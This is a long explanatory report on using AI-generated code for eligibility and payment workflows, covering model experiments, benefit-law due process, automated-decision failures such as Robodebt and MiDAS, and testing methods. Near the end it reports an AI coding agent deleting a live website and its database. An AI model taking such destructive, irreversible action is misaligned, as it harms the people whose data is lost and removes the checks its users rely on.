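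In the first experiment, the researchers asked all three models questions such as who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. When a question asked for all of a program's criteria at once, the answers averaged 4.5 for relevance but only 2.0 for completeness. In the second, they gave GPT-4o the official policy documents, and its answers were then mostly accurate but still incomplete. One summary of Pennsylvania's SNAP policy got full marks for accuracy and the lowest possible mark for completeness. A summary like that is a poor basis for code, because a missing exemption is hard to notice. The two scorers were not experts in the states' policies.

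The third experiment was the first to produce output a computer could use. Without a template, GPT-4o's output varied too much with the wording of the request, so the researchers wrote one by hand, a fixed list of rules with blank values. GPT-4o then filled in the values for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory alone, it got none of the income or asset limits right in any of the three states. It did much better on rules that are the same nationwide, scoring 100% on work requirements in all three states and on citizenship in Georgia and Pennsylvania.

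The researchers then added retrieval, in which software searches the state's policy manuals and passes the relevant excerpts to the model. All but three categories were now fully correct: the length of the renewal period in Georgia, deductions in Pennsylvania and the monthly benefit in Texas. They traced the Georgia error to a document missing from their collection, which led the model to take its answer from the text it did receive. Retrieval therefore removes most wrong numbers but makes the results depend on whoever assembles the documents.

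In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a working program that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. They gave it the right policy excerpt and tried three kinds of request.

| Request | What came back |
|---|---|
| Short instruction | Unusable code with wrong results. One rule relied on the applicant's school status, which the program never asked for, so it crashed |
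| Detailed instructions in eight steps | Code that ran and was partly correct, with limits written in as fixed numbers |
| Three stages: summary, outline, then code | Code that didn't run, because each stage lost details that the next one needed |

The errors in the staged version were more dangerous than the crashes. Its summary said that people aged 51 to 59 must register, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. Its outline then exempted every caretaker, without checking whom they cared for. If the final code had run, it would have wrongly refused benefits to some people and wrongly excused others from registering. No set of expert-written test cases existed, so the researchers judged the programs by reading and trying them, and the experiment gives no error rate.

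### What newer models do

Models have since become much better at this kind of translation, at least where the source text is clear and someone can supply correct answers to test against.

US tax forms meet both conditions. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn tax forms and their instructions into programs, then tested the programs on returns that accountants had written and the models had never seen. The table gives the share of returns that each program got entirely right. The middle column shows results for programs written in one attempt, and the last column shows results after the model also ran its program on a separate set of worked returns and revised it.

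| Model | One attempt | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 17.5% | 37.5% |

GPT-6 did far worse when it worked out each return itself instead of writing a program, getting 38% entirely right, or 66% with web search. This favours generated code over having a model apply the rules directly when those rules are pure arithmetic. Larger models also have an advantage. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did best when it turned the tax case and part of the statute into code without any examples, while smaller models solved only a handful of cases that way.

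Benefits rules are harder for the models than tax forms. A tax form gives ordinary people line-by-line instructions, and the worked returns gave the right value for every line, so the models got feedback on where they had gone wrong. A SNAP manual can run to thousands of pages, and the Georgetown team found individual rules spread across several sections of one manual. To get the gains in the last column, an agency has to produce worked cases with trustworthy answers, including one for the 67-year-old's household.

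An earlier model did much worse on permit rules, which are closer in form to benefits rules. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 turn articles of a Dutch environmental law into decision charts and compared them with the charts the Dutch government uses to tell people whether they need a permit. Even when the model received the correct list of questions and possible answers, its charts agreed with the official ones on only 51% to 53% of test scenarios on average. Results varied a lot between attempts. When only the best of five attempts at each chart was counted, a third of the charts matched the official ones completely.

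Graus's test was strict, because it counted rare combinations of answers as heavily as common ones and ran the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. More worryingly, a reviewer couldn't have identified the bad charts by their shape. One generated chart, on reporting wind turbine noise, looked very similar to the official version but agreed with it on only 30% of scenarios. Another, on alarm systems, had two decision steps where the official chart had nine, yet gave the right result in every scenario.

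A test can also overstate the accuracy of generated code if the person who wrote the test misread the law in the same way as the model. Bae (2026) measured this in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, using Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized. Four models wrote programs from the legal text, and their results were checked against Bae's own coded reading of the law and against what the companies had stated in their annual reports. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the exact provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's reading in 98.9% of cases and with the annual reports in 89.0%.

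The ten-point gap isn't a clean error rate, because companies misreport their status and Bae's version left out an ownership rule that matters for firms in large groups. But nobody would have known about the gap from the first score alone. In the benefits office, a tester who believes the gross test covers everybody will enter "refuse" as the correct answer for the mother and daughter, and the faulty code will pass.

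Dates caused much of the trouble in Bae's cases. An amendment moved some firms out of the small-business category, but a transitional provision at the end of the law, outside its main text, let them stay until March 2018. Including that provision raised agreement with the companies' records from 83–86% to about 90%. In a US income tax comparison, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of the returns. SNAP and Medicaid are now going through large changes, and a model may have learned mainly from the old rules.

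Chatbots that answer questions about benefits have improved less than code generation. In October 2026, the best model scored 76.9% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which has 459 SNAP question scenarios and marking criteria that policy experts validated. That model could search the web and ask the user follow-up questions. In Vals AI's first analysis, published in June, models without either ability averaged 28.2%. The ability to ask follow-up questions raised that average to 52.7%, while web search alone raised it to 32.7%. Similarly, a model that codes a rule from one typed sentence without asking questions has no chance to learn that some applicants are over 60.

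### What states use now

The AI tools that states have announced mostly read cases or help people with paperwork. None of the public accounts describes a state that lets AI-generated code decide eligibility.

| Place | Tool | Does it write eligibility code? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Reads SNAP cases before payment and flags discrepancies for staff | No |
| Michigan | Scans documents such as pay stubs and enters the information | No |
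| Florida | An AI check of SNAP eligibility, in the 2027 budget | Not described as doing so |
| New Hampshire | Work with Google Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment claims | No |
| Several states | Chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid | No |

Michigan has given the most detail. In March 2026 an official told state senators that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, while the new tool could scan every case before money went out. The state later said the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI and that staff remain responsible for all decisions, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, asked how well the state had tested the tool. The department's published answers describe data safeguards but give no accuracy figures.

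A case reader is a model step, so it may flag a correct case or miss a wrong one, but a person sees each flag before anything happens. The generated renewal rule would refuse households on its own.

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes the plans for Florida and New Hampshire. New Hampshire's project concerns unemployment insurance, so it isn't evidence about food assistance. Florida's deserves more attention because "checking eligibility" could mean reading documents for a caseworker or applying the rules, and the short description doesn't specify which. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, is working with Anthropic on Claude-based tools that help caseworkers process SNAP cases, but the announcement doesn't mention generating eligibility code.

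The Veterans Affairs script that ProPublica reported on in 2025 used a model to judge contracts, not to decide anyone's benefits, so it belongs with the tools that read documents.

Generated code could still affect eligibility decisions without anyone announcing it. In 2025 Georgetown researchers interviewed 24 officials in seven states about the systems behind benefits applications. Digital Government Hub's list of products that hold states' coded rules includes old mainframe programs, spreadsheets that a computer processes automatically, and scripts that imitate a clerk's clicks. An employee or contractor updating one of those spreadsheets could ask an AI model for the new formula, and it would look like any other formula. One state official described updating the old systems after a policy change as "a scramble".

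### Pressure from the 2025 budget law

H.R. 1, the 2025 federal budget law, gives states strong reasons to automate. The federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 a state will have to pay part of it if its payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is the total a state overpaid plus the total it underpaid, divided by all the benefits it issued. The state's share starts at 5% of benefit costs and rises with the error rate (Chohlas-Wood 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). A state that issues $3 billion a year would owe $150 million at 6.0% and nothing at 5.9%.

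This rate doesn't count households that are wrongly refused, because USDA estimates it from the states' reviews of a random sample of households that receive SNAP. If the faulty workflow had paid the mother and daughter $87 instead of $167, the $80 shortfall could have counted as an error, but paying them nothing doesn't count. USDA reviews refusals separately, but the new charges don't depend on that review. The faulty rule might even improve a state's rate, because it removes from the rolls some households with wages, a pension, medical bills and high rent, whose benefit amounts are easier to get wrong.

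States can't detect this kind of fault from the number they will watch most closely from 2027, though this doesn't mean that they want to refuse eligible people.

The argument for using AI to read case files rests so far on estimates. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of SNAP cases before payment, using USDA's data on past errors. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags that point to a specific problem. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags are right. Nobody has measured either figure in a working SNAP office, and Chohlas-Wood calls the technology's effectiveness here largely unproven. The AI also can't detect income that an applicant never reported. The data covers only households that received benefits, so the simulation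 can't estimate wrong refusals.

H.R. 1 will also add to agencies' work next year, when SNAP and Medicaid bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks. A policy analyst told Axios that states are giving some of these tasks to AI. Work requirements consist largely of exemptions, such as those for people who are ill or caring for someone, and GPT-4o dropped exemptions of this kind in Georgetown's fourth experiment. With more frequent checks, agencies would also apply a faulty rule more often. A caregiver whom the code wrongly treats as able to work could regain coverage after one check and lose it again at the next, unless someone corrects the code as well as the case.

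## What do benefits rules require of software that refuses or ends support?

In the 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments on a caseworker's recommendation. The family could object in writing beforehand, but could argue its case in person only after the money had stopped. Recipients sued, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the U.S. Supreme Court held that due process requires a hearing before the government ends this kind of aid, because many families had nothing else to live on.

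The hearing can be informal, but the recipient must first get timely notice with detailed reasons. At the hearing, the recipient must be able to question adverse witnesses and present evidence and arguments in person. Recipients may bring a lawyer, though the government doesn't have to provide one. The U.S. Supreme Court also required the decision-maker to be impartial and to state the reason for the decision and the evidence behind it.

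In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court limited the ruling by letting the government stop Social Security disability payments, which don't depend on financial need, before a hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the burden of extra safeguards. SNAP and Medicaid do depend on need, and Medicaid's regulations require hearings that meet the *Goldberg* standard.

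The benefits office's renewal workflow might send the 67-year-old and her daughter a letter that reads, "Your income is over the limit." This gives a reason, but the household can't tell which of SNAP's two income limits the code applied. If the letter read "gross income $2,400, gross limit $2,292, net income not tested", a legal aid worker could quickly see that the code had applied the wrong limit. The workflow already has these figures, but somebody has to ask for the letter to include them.

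### Notices and hearings in SNAP and Medicaid

The SNAP rules are in Title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations and the Medicaid rules are in Title 42.

| | SNAP (sections 273.13 and 273.15) | Medicaid (sections 431.210 to 431.244) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a cut | Usually at least 10 days | Usually at least 10 days |
| What the notice must contain | The action, the reason and the right to a hearing, in plain language | The action, the specific reasons, the regulation behind them and the right to a hearing |
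| Time to ask for a hearing | 90 days | Set by the state, up to 90 days |
| Aid during the appeal | Continues if the household asks within the notice period, but only until its approved period ends | Continues if the person asks before the cut takes effect, with some exceptions |
| Decision | Within 60 days of the request | Ordinarily within 90 days |

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court declined to say that New York City's seven days' notice was always too short, so the ruling didn't set the 10-day notice period. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Legal Aspects Manual* nevertheless treats the 10 days as part of the due process that the ruling guarantees.

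SNAP households have less protection at renewal. The state approves a household for a fixed period, often six or twelve months, and aid ends after that period unless the state renews it. A household refused at renewal can appeal but gets no SNAP benefits while it waits. If the mother and daughter waited 60 days for a decision and won, the state would owe them about $334 for the two months, but they would already have had to buy food without it. Medicaid coverage doesn't expire the way SNAP aid does, so a person who appeals in time normally stays covered until the decision.

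A generated workflow could break these rules even if it calculated every income correctly. If it ends the benefit before sending the letter and the sending step then fails, the household may first learn of the change at the supermarket checkout. The workflow might also count the 10 days from when it creates the letter, even though the print room mails letters only on Mondays.

Appeals are easy to overlook. Suppose a man phones before his Medicaid ends to ask for a hearing, and a clerk records the request in the appeals database. If the workflow doesn't check that database, it will end his coverage on the scheduled date.

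If a model writes the letters, they may cite a regulation that doesn't exist or, as with refused loans, give a made-up reason. A fixed table that pairs each refusal code with its regulation and wording avoids this.

Both programs let people examine their case file and the documents the state will use at the hearing. When a workflow made the decision, the state needs the income figures the workflow used and the version of the rule it ran that day. An office that has since regenerated the workflow may no longer have that version. The official who hears the appeal can't have been directly involved in the original decision, and simply rerunning the workflow would defeat the purpose of that requirement.

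### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Courts have applied these duties to four well-known automated systems. People designed and coded all four. The systems were in use by 2019, before language models could write software of this kind, so they serve here as precedents.

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for aides who help people with disabilities wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, nurses judged how many hours each person needed. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire, and each group got a fixed number of hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

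The nurses who did the assessments could tell people only that the computer had set the hours. In the lawsuits that followed, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the computer had calculated them. Closer examination found that coding mistakes in how the software handled some conditions, including cerebral palsy and diabetes, had caused part of the cuts the state had been defending.

In November 2016 a federal judge ruled that Arkansas's notices violated due process because they didn't adequately explain reductions in care. In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm that allocated care because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. Neither ruling required a finding that the algorithm was a bad way to allocate care.

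The federal ruling matters most for generated workflows because an office that can't explain a calculation can't write a valid notice about it, even if the calculation is right. If a contractor generated a workflow that sets care hours, the state would need an employee who could trace one person's answers through the rules to the final number of hours.

### Tennessee's Medicaid system

People can qualify for Medicaid for several reasons, including low income, pregnancy and disability. Federal rules (section 435.916) require a state to consider all of them before deciding that somebody no longer qualifies. A worker who types "End coverage for adults over the income limit" would probably get code that checks only income. A parent who goes over the limit might still qualify because of a disability, but that code would end the parent's coverage without checking.

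Tennessee's system, TennCare Connect, failed in this way. The consulting firm Deloitte and other contractors built it for more than $400 million, and it went into use statewide in 2019. In 2020, 35 adults and children sued over lost coverage. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled for the class they represented, finding violations of Medicaid law, due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He found that the system had failed to load data, assigned people to the wrong households and decided eligibility wrongly, and that the state had ended coverage without considering every way people might qualify. He wrote that getting the coverage one is entitled to should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering".

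These errors occurred despite years of work and a budget of hundreds of millions. A generated workflow takes minutes to build, so the office would have to set aside time to test it.

### Computer matches

Agencies often compare lists of recipients with other records, such as wage files, prison rolls and death records. A worker could ask an AI tool to automate this in one sentence: "Each night, compare our SNAP households with the state wage file and end support for anyone over the limit."

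Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, a workflow generally can't cut a person's federal benefits because of a match against federal records until the agency has independently verified the information and given the person notice and a chance to contest it. For income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it, and when. SNAP has a similar rule for its income matches (section 273.2(f)(9)). Medicaid requires states to ask the person for more information before ending coverage because of a match (section 435.952). Some data needs no further check, such as the Social Security Administration's record of the benefits it pays.

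These rules exist because matched records can mislead even when they are accurate. A wage file usually holds quarterly totals, so a woman who earned $7,500 in July and then lost her job appears to earn an average of $2,500 a month through September. If somebody mistyped a Social Security number, the wages may also belong to someone else.

USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies, describes a Texas bot that compares state and Social Security death records with the SNAP caseload. When the bot finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case so that the state sends a notice of adverse action. A living person wrongly listed as dead would therefore get a letter and some time to object. The two sources of death records aren't fully independent, however, because the Social Security Administration gets many of its records from the states.

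### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with employers' records. It often spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could seem to have hidden income. MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer came within about ten days, it could find the person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

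The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, so a person accused of wrongly claiming $5,000 could owe $25,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest. The state could take this money from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed about 93% of them. In a larger count of 40,195 automated findings, 85% were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those accusations were wrong, about half the rate for the automated findings.

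Michigan stopped the automated findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 its Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of their right to due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

MiDAS made two mistakes that generated code could easily repeat. If a worker asks for weekly income and the file has only quarterly totals, the obvious way to fill the gap is to divide by 13. A workflow also needs a rule for when nobody replies. In the invoice example, a badly written condition paid the supplier when the manager was on holiday. In a benefits workflow, the same error would produce a finding of fraud when nobody replied.

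### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the government divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each two-week period.

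Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The A$26,000 total averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The student correctly reported no income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they failed to declare A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

The Australian government demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. It had conceded in an earlier case that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

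In a July 2023 report, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that, before the scheme began, officials had received advice that averaging would need a change in the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its 57 recommendations included telling people in plain language when automation is involved in a decision and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

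Robodebt's software did what officials wanted, so better code testing wouldn't have stopped it. Testing can show that a workflow follows its instructions, but someone still has to check that the instructions are lawful.

### Decisions reserved for public employees

SNAP has a safeguard that Australia's scheme lacked. Federal law requires states to use public employees hired under a civil-service system (merit staff) for what USDA calls certification. This includes interviewing applicants, deciding eligibility and benefit amounts, and making case changes that may affect either.

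Contractors can answer general questions and help people apply, but according to USDA, those who do data entry can't fill in any field that could affect a household's eligibility or benefit. Contractors who write or generate the eligibility code have far more influence, because one line can cause thousands of households to be refused. States have long let contractors write such code, on the understanding that merit staff remain responsible for the decisions.

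A renewal workflow that refuses households on its own strains the arrangement in which merit workers decide cases. In USDA's examples, a Georgia bot fills in renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a merit worker reviews and certifies the case. Bots in Illinois and New Mexico finish periodic reports by themselves, but only when the household reports no changes. Incomplete reports and any that show a change go to a merit worker.

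USDA may loosen this rule. *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a May memo, explains that the department is reviewing the requirement in light of new federal personnel guidance, which gives states more choice over staffing. For now, a state that wants other staff to certify households must apply to run a demonstration project.

### Federal approval before a state automates

Under USDA's 2025 memo, states only have to notify the department of a "major change" when they use the kinds of bot already described or simple chatbots. They need its approval before using any other automation, including all other AI. They must explain how they will limit bias, protect access and monitor accuracy, and summarize how they could audit an individual action if someone appeals.

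The state would probably need approval for the AI-generated renewal workflow, whoever wrote the code. Its fixed rules resemble those of the bots that need only a notice, but no bot on the list refuses a household because of its income. A generated workflow that only processed reports with no changes, like the one in Illinois, would probably need only a notice.

The memo is guidance and doesn't have the force of law, although the regulations it interprets do. It was still in use in May 2026, when USDA's *Process and Technology Improvement Grants* (2026) limited automation funding to the kinds acknowledged in the memo. The Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that runs SNAP, became the Food and Nutrition Administration in June.

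The memo requires approval for tools that flag case records for extra review, as Michigan's tool does. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada and West Virginia have invested in similar AI. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the ACLU asked whether Michigan had obtained federal approval before using the tool. It also asked whether the tool makes mistakes on complicated applications or on applications from people whose first language isn't English.

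States that want federal money to help fund a SNAP computer project costing $6 million or more must also get USDA's approval in advance. USDA sets conditions that a new eligibility system must meet before it moves from user testing to a pilot, and from the pilot to full use. For Medicaid, the federal government pays 90% of the cost of building an approved system, against the usual 50% for administration, but only if the system meets federal conditions.

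The cost threshold for advance approval is based on the assumption that important software is expensive. A caseworker can generate a renewal rule for almost nothing, far below that threshold. The duty to report major changes doesn't depend on cost, and it covers new functions in systems used for certification. But it works only if someone at the agency knows about the change and recognizes it as major.

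Reporting could expose an error like the one in the mother and daughter's case. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarizes federal notices, a USDA proposal from January would have states report data every quarter from just before a major change until a year after it was fully in place. They would report separate figures for households with an older or disabled member. If the code wrongly applied the gross income test to these households, their refusals should rise while other households' stayed about the same.

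### Federal agencies' own use of AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memo and kept many of its safeguards. It applies to Social Security and veterans' benefits, which federal agencies run, but not to SNAP or Medicaid workflows run by states.

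The strictest requirements are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that this includes AI used to decide whether a person still qualifies for benefits, detect fraud or impose penalties. AI can be high-impact even if a person reviews its output. For these uses an agency must:

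- test the system before use, under conditions close to real ones
- write an impact assessment, which someone who didn't work on the system must review
- monitor the results and train the staff who use it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to send comments, where appropriate

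An agency had to stop using any high-impact AI that didn't meet these requirements by 3 April 2026. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memo gives the public no rights, so a veteran refused benefits by an untested tool could not sue under it, though due process would still apply.

An AI-generated workflow is hard to place under this memo. OMB excludes systems whose behaviour follows "only" rules defined by humans, and USDA (2024) used similar words in a framework for states' use of AI. The employee only asked the workflow to compare income with the limits, and the model applied the gross test to everybody, so on a literal reading no human defined that rule. An agency could still argue that the employee defined the rules by typing the request.

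On the other hand, both documents cover functions that implement or rely on AI, and the finished code needs no AI to run. Neither exclusion mentions code that a model wrote, so an agency could probably defend either reading. The USDA framework now carries less weight because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. That order had also prompted a similar HHS plan that covered Medicaid.

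Compliance with M-25-21 has been uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the April deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others. HHS, which oversees Medicaid, had posted no updated inventory and didn't reply. The Department of Energy had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them.

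ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that an inspector general examined five high-impact uses of AI at the IRS and found no documented impact assessment for two and no record of data quality tests for four. These tools help choose which cases the IRS works on. Staff said they had checked the data, but without records nobody else can confirm it.

The Small Business Administration was testing a system from the data company Palantir to find fraud in pandemic loans. Managers had left it out of the agency's AI inventory and said it wasn't high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, and the agency accepted all six of the office's recommendations, including one for a better way to identify high-impact uses.

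## Which checks catch these errors?

The finance, health and benefits rules mostly let organizations choose their own tests. The choice matters because a test that exposes a missing age exemption will not expose a double payment. Some faults also appear only after launch, when the workflow is used with real banks and households.

### Tests written from the rule

A test compares the workflow's answer with a correct answer, which has to come from outside the workflow. If the bookkeeper asks the AI model that wrote the invoice workflow to write its tests too, the model may misread the request the same way twice. The tests would then pass despite the error.

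A safer method is to go through the law, contract or company policy sentence by sentence and write at least one case for each, with the right result, before anyone reads the code. For the three example workflows, the cases might include these:

| Rule | Test case | Right result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP's gross income test exempts households with a member aged 60 or over | The 67-year-old and her daughter, with $2,400 gross income | Renew | The code applies the gross test to everyone |
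| A manager approves invoices above $10,000 | An invoice for £9,500 | Ask the manager | The limit has no currency |
| No approval, no payment | A $30,000 invoice that nobody answers for a day | Don't pay | The code treats silence as a yes |
| Pay each invoice once | The bank accepts $48,250 but its reply never arrives | One payment | The retry carries a new key |
| List every overdue patient | Two Maria Garcias with the same birth date, one tested last week | List the other one | The code matches patients by name and birth date |

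The person who fills in the third column may share the model's misreading, so it helps if two people work out the answers separately.

Tests like these also miss anything the rule leaves out. If the company has no policy on changed bank details, nobody will write a test for the fraudster's invoice. Because testers usually type in clean data, the tests are also unlikely to catch a model step that misreads a scanned pay slip.

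### How many cases are enough?

Many offices test on a random batch of old cases instead, because those are easy to get. Whether the batch contains a case that triggers the fault is a matter of chance. If the fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of including at least one affected case has to bring that figure down to 5%. For a fault that affects 1% of cases:

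0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 cases. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the share.

| Share of cases the fault affects | Random cases needed | Work at 15 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 37 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |

The last column is based on a person working out each correct answer by hand. At that pace, one person testing random cases would need more than four months to find a fault that affects one case in a thousand.

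A system can also pass a random test and still make many errors. If 299 random cases all come out right, the tester can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%. In an office with 10,000 renewals a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 wrong decisions a month.

Testing by group takes far fewer cases. In the earlier example, the workflow left out the higher income limit for households with a disabled member and wrongly refused 200 of 10,000 households. That is 2% of all households but 13% of the 1,500 with a disabled member. A tester who samples only from that group needs 21 random cases instead of 149. A tester who knows about the higher limit needs only one, a household from that group with an income between the two limits.

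Most of the groups worth sampling can be found in the law's exceptions. Others are groups whose records are prone to errors, such as patients whose doctor has left or whose names have accents. Random cases are still useful for finding faults that nobody thought of.

### Checking a rule against every case

For a fixed rule, a computer can sometimes check every possible case instead of a sample, which engineers call formal verification. Someone writes down a property the rule must always have, such as "never refuse a household with a member aged 60 or over because of its gross income". A program then either proves that the code has the property or finds a case that breaks it. For the faulty SNAP code, it would find a household like the mother and daughter's in seconds.

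This method suits benefits and payment rules because they are mostly comparisons and simple arithmetic, but there is little public evidence on how well it works on such rules when AI writes them. As with a written test, someone has to know about the exemption to write the property. The method also doesn't check the data, so a rule that passes can still refuse a household whose income the model step misread.

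### Trying to read another patient's record

To test whether the clinic's web page is secure, a tester has to try to get access they shouldn't have, because signing in and seeing the right patients only shows that the page works. The tester should create two made-up clinicians with one made-up patient each, sign in as the first clinician and request the second one's patient. They should then send the same request straight to the database, using the key from the browser and no login, and try to change the record as well as read it.

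This check takes perhaps an hour with some technical help, and it would have caught the flaw that let Tobias Brunner open a patient system with one command. Signing in with an outside account would have shown that a login built with Grok accepted anyone with a Google account.

The test doesn't find records that the workflow automatically sends to the wrong people. To find those, somebody has to compare the contents of the eight clinicians' inboxes, the run logs and the data sent to the AI company with what each recipient needs. Since an AI tool may rewrite the whole app for a small edit, the clinic would have to repeat both checks after every change.

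### Running beside the old process

In a parallel run, the old process and the new workflow both handle real cases, but only the old process's decisions take effect. Staff review every case where the two disagree. This finds faults that no tester thought of. If caseworkers have been applying the higher limit for disabled members, all 200 wrong refusals show up as disagreements in the first month.

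The staff also have to investigate the old process's mistakes. If caseworkers get 3% of 10,000 renewals wrong, the office will have about 500 disagreements, 300 of them caused by caseworker errors. Investigating all 500 at 15 minutes each would take about 125 hours, although the office would also get to correct 300 wrong decisions.

An agency can at least run the new rule over its existing cases and count the people who would lose support. Arkansas didn't do this before its algorithm cut people's home care. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued over the cuts, told Axios that the state had made no projection of how large the cuts would be.

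A parallel run misses any error that the old and new processes share, so it wouldn't have helped the 29 states whose Medicaid systems were already assessing households as a whole. It also misses events that don't happen during the run, such as the October change in SNAP limits. It can't reveal a double payment caused by a lost bank reply either, because the workflow sends no money during the run.

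### A small launch with outside limits

A company can start the invoice workflow in one branch, and a state can start a benefits workflow in one county. Amanda Renteria, who runs Code for America, told Axios that states should try AI programs in small counties before using them statewide. If the county has 300 renewals a month, the missing limit would cause the workflow to wrongly refuse about 6 households there instead of 200 across the state.

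A small launch can also miss the fault. Six extra refusals are easy to overlook, and a rural county with low rents may have few households like the mother and daughter's. It's better to launch in a few counties that differ from one another.

Limits on access and spending matter most when they sit outside the generated code. If the $50,000 daily cap is a step in the workflow, the next edit may remove it, but a cap that the bank enforces stays in place whatever the model writes. Some banks also let a company restrict payments to accounts that a person has approved, which would stop the payment to the fraudster's new account. For a database, the equivalent is a separate login that can read only names and test dates.

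*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what can happen without such limits. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the live site, including a database with years of course data. A set-up mistake on his new laptop had led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev said he had let the agent make and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

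### Reconciliation and alerts

Once the workflow is live, someone can compare its records with an independent source every day, which accountants call reconciliation. If the workflow paid $48,250 twice but recorded it once in the ledger, the bank's list of payments would show both payments, and the bookkeeper would catch the error the next morning. Comparing the ledger with the workflow's run log would miss it, because both come from the workflow.

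Reconciliation works for people as well as money. Each of the clinic's 12,000 patients should be classified as overdue, up to date or exempt, and the three totals should add up to 12,000. If the emailed lists contain fewer names than the overdue total, the workflow has dropped somebody, perhaps a patient whose doctor has left. These counts would not catch the Maria Garcia error, because the workflow puts both women in the "up to date" group. Checking that each laboratory result belongs to only one patient would catch it. In the benefits office, the number of refusals should match the number of notices the print room mailed.

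Reconciliation also does not catch the fraudster's invoice, because the ledger and the bank both show one payment of $9,400 to the same account. The only error is that the fraudster owns that account.

Alerts look for sudden changes instead. Renteria suggested watching for sharp drops in eligibility, which could mean that a system needs correcting. How well this works depends on the size of the group. If the office normally refuses 8% of households, chance alone would keep monthly refusals in the first two rows of this table within the usual range most of the time:

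| Group | Usual refusals | Usual range | With the missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 households | 800 | 746–854 | 1,000 |
| One county, 300 households | 24 | 15–33 | 30 |
| Households with a disabled member in that county, 45 | 3 or 4 | 0–7 | 9 or 10 |

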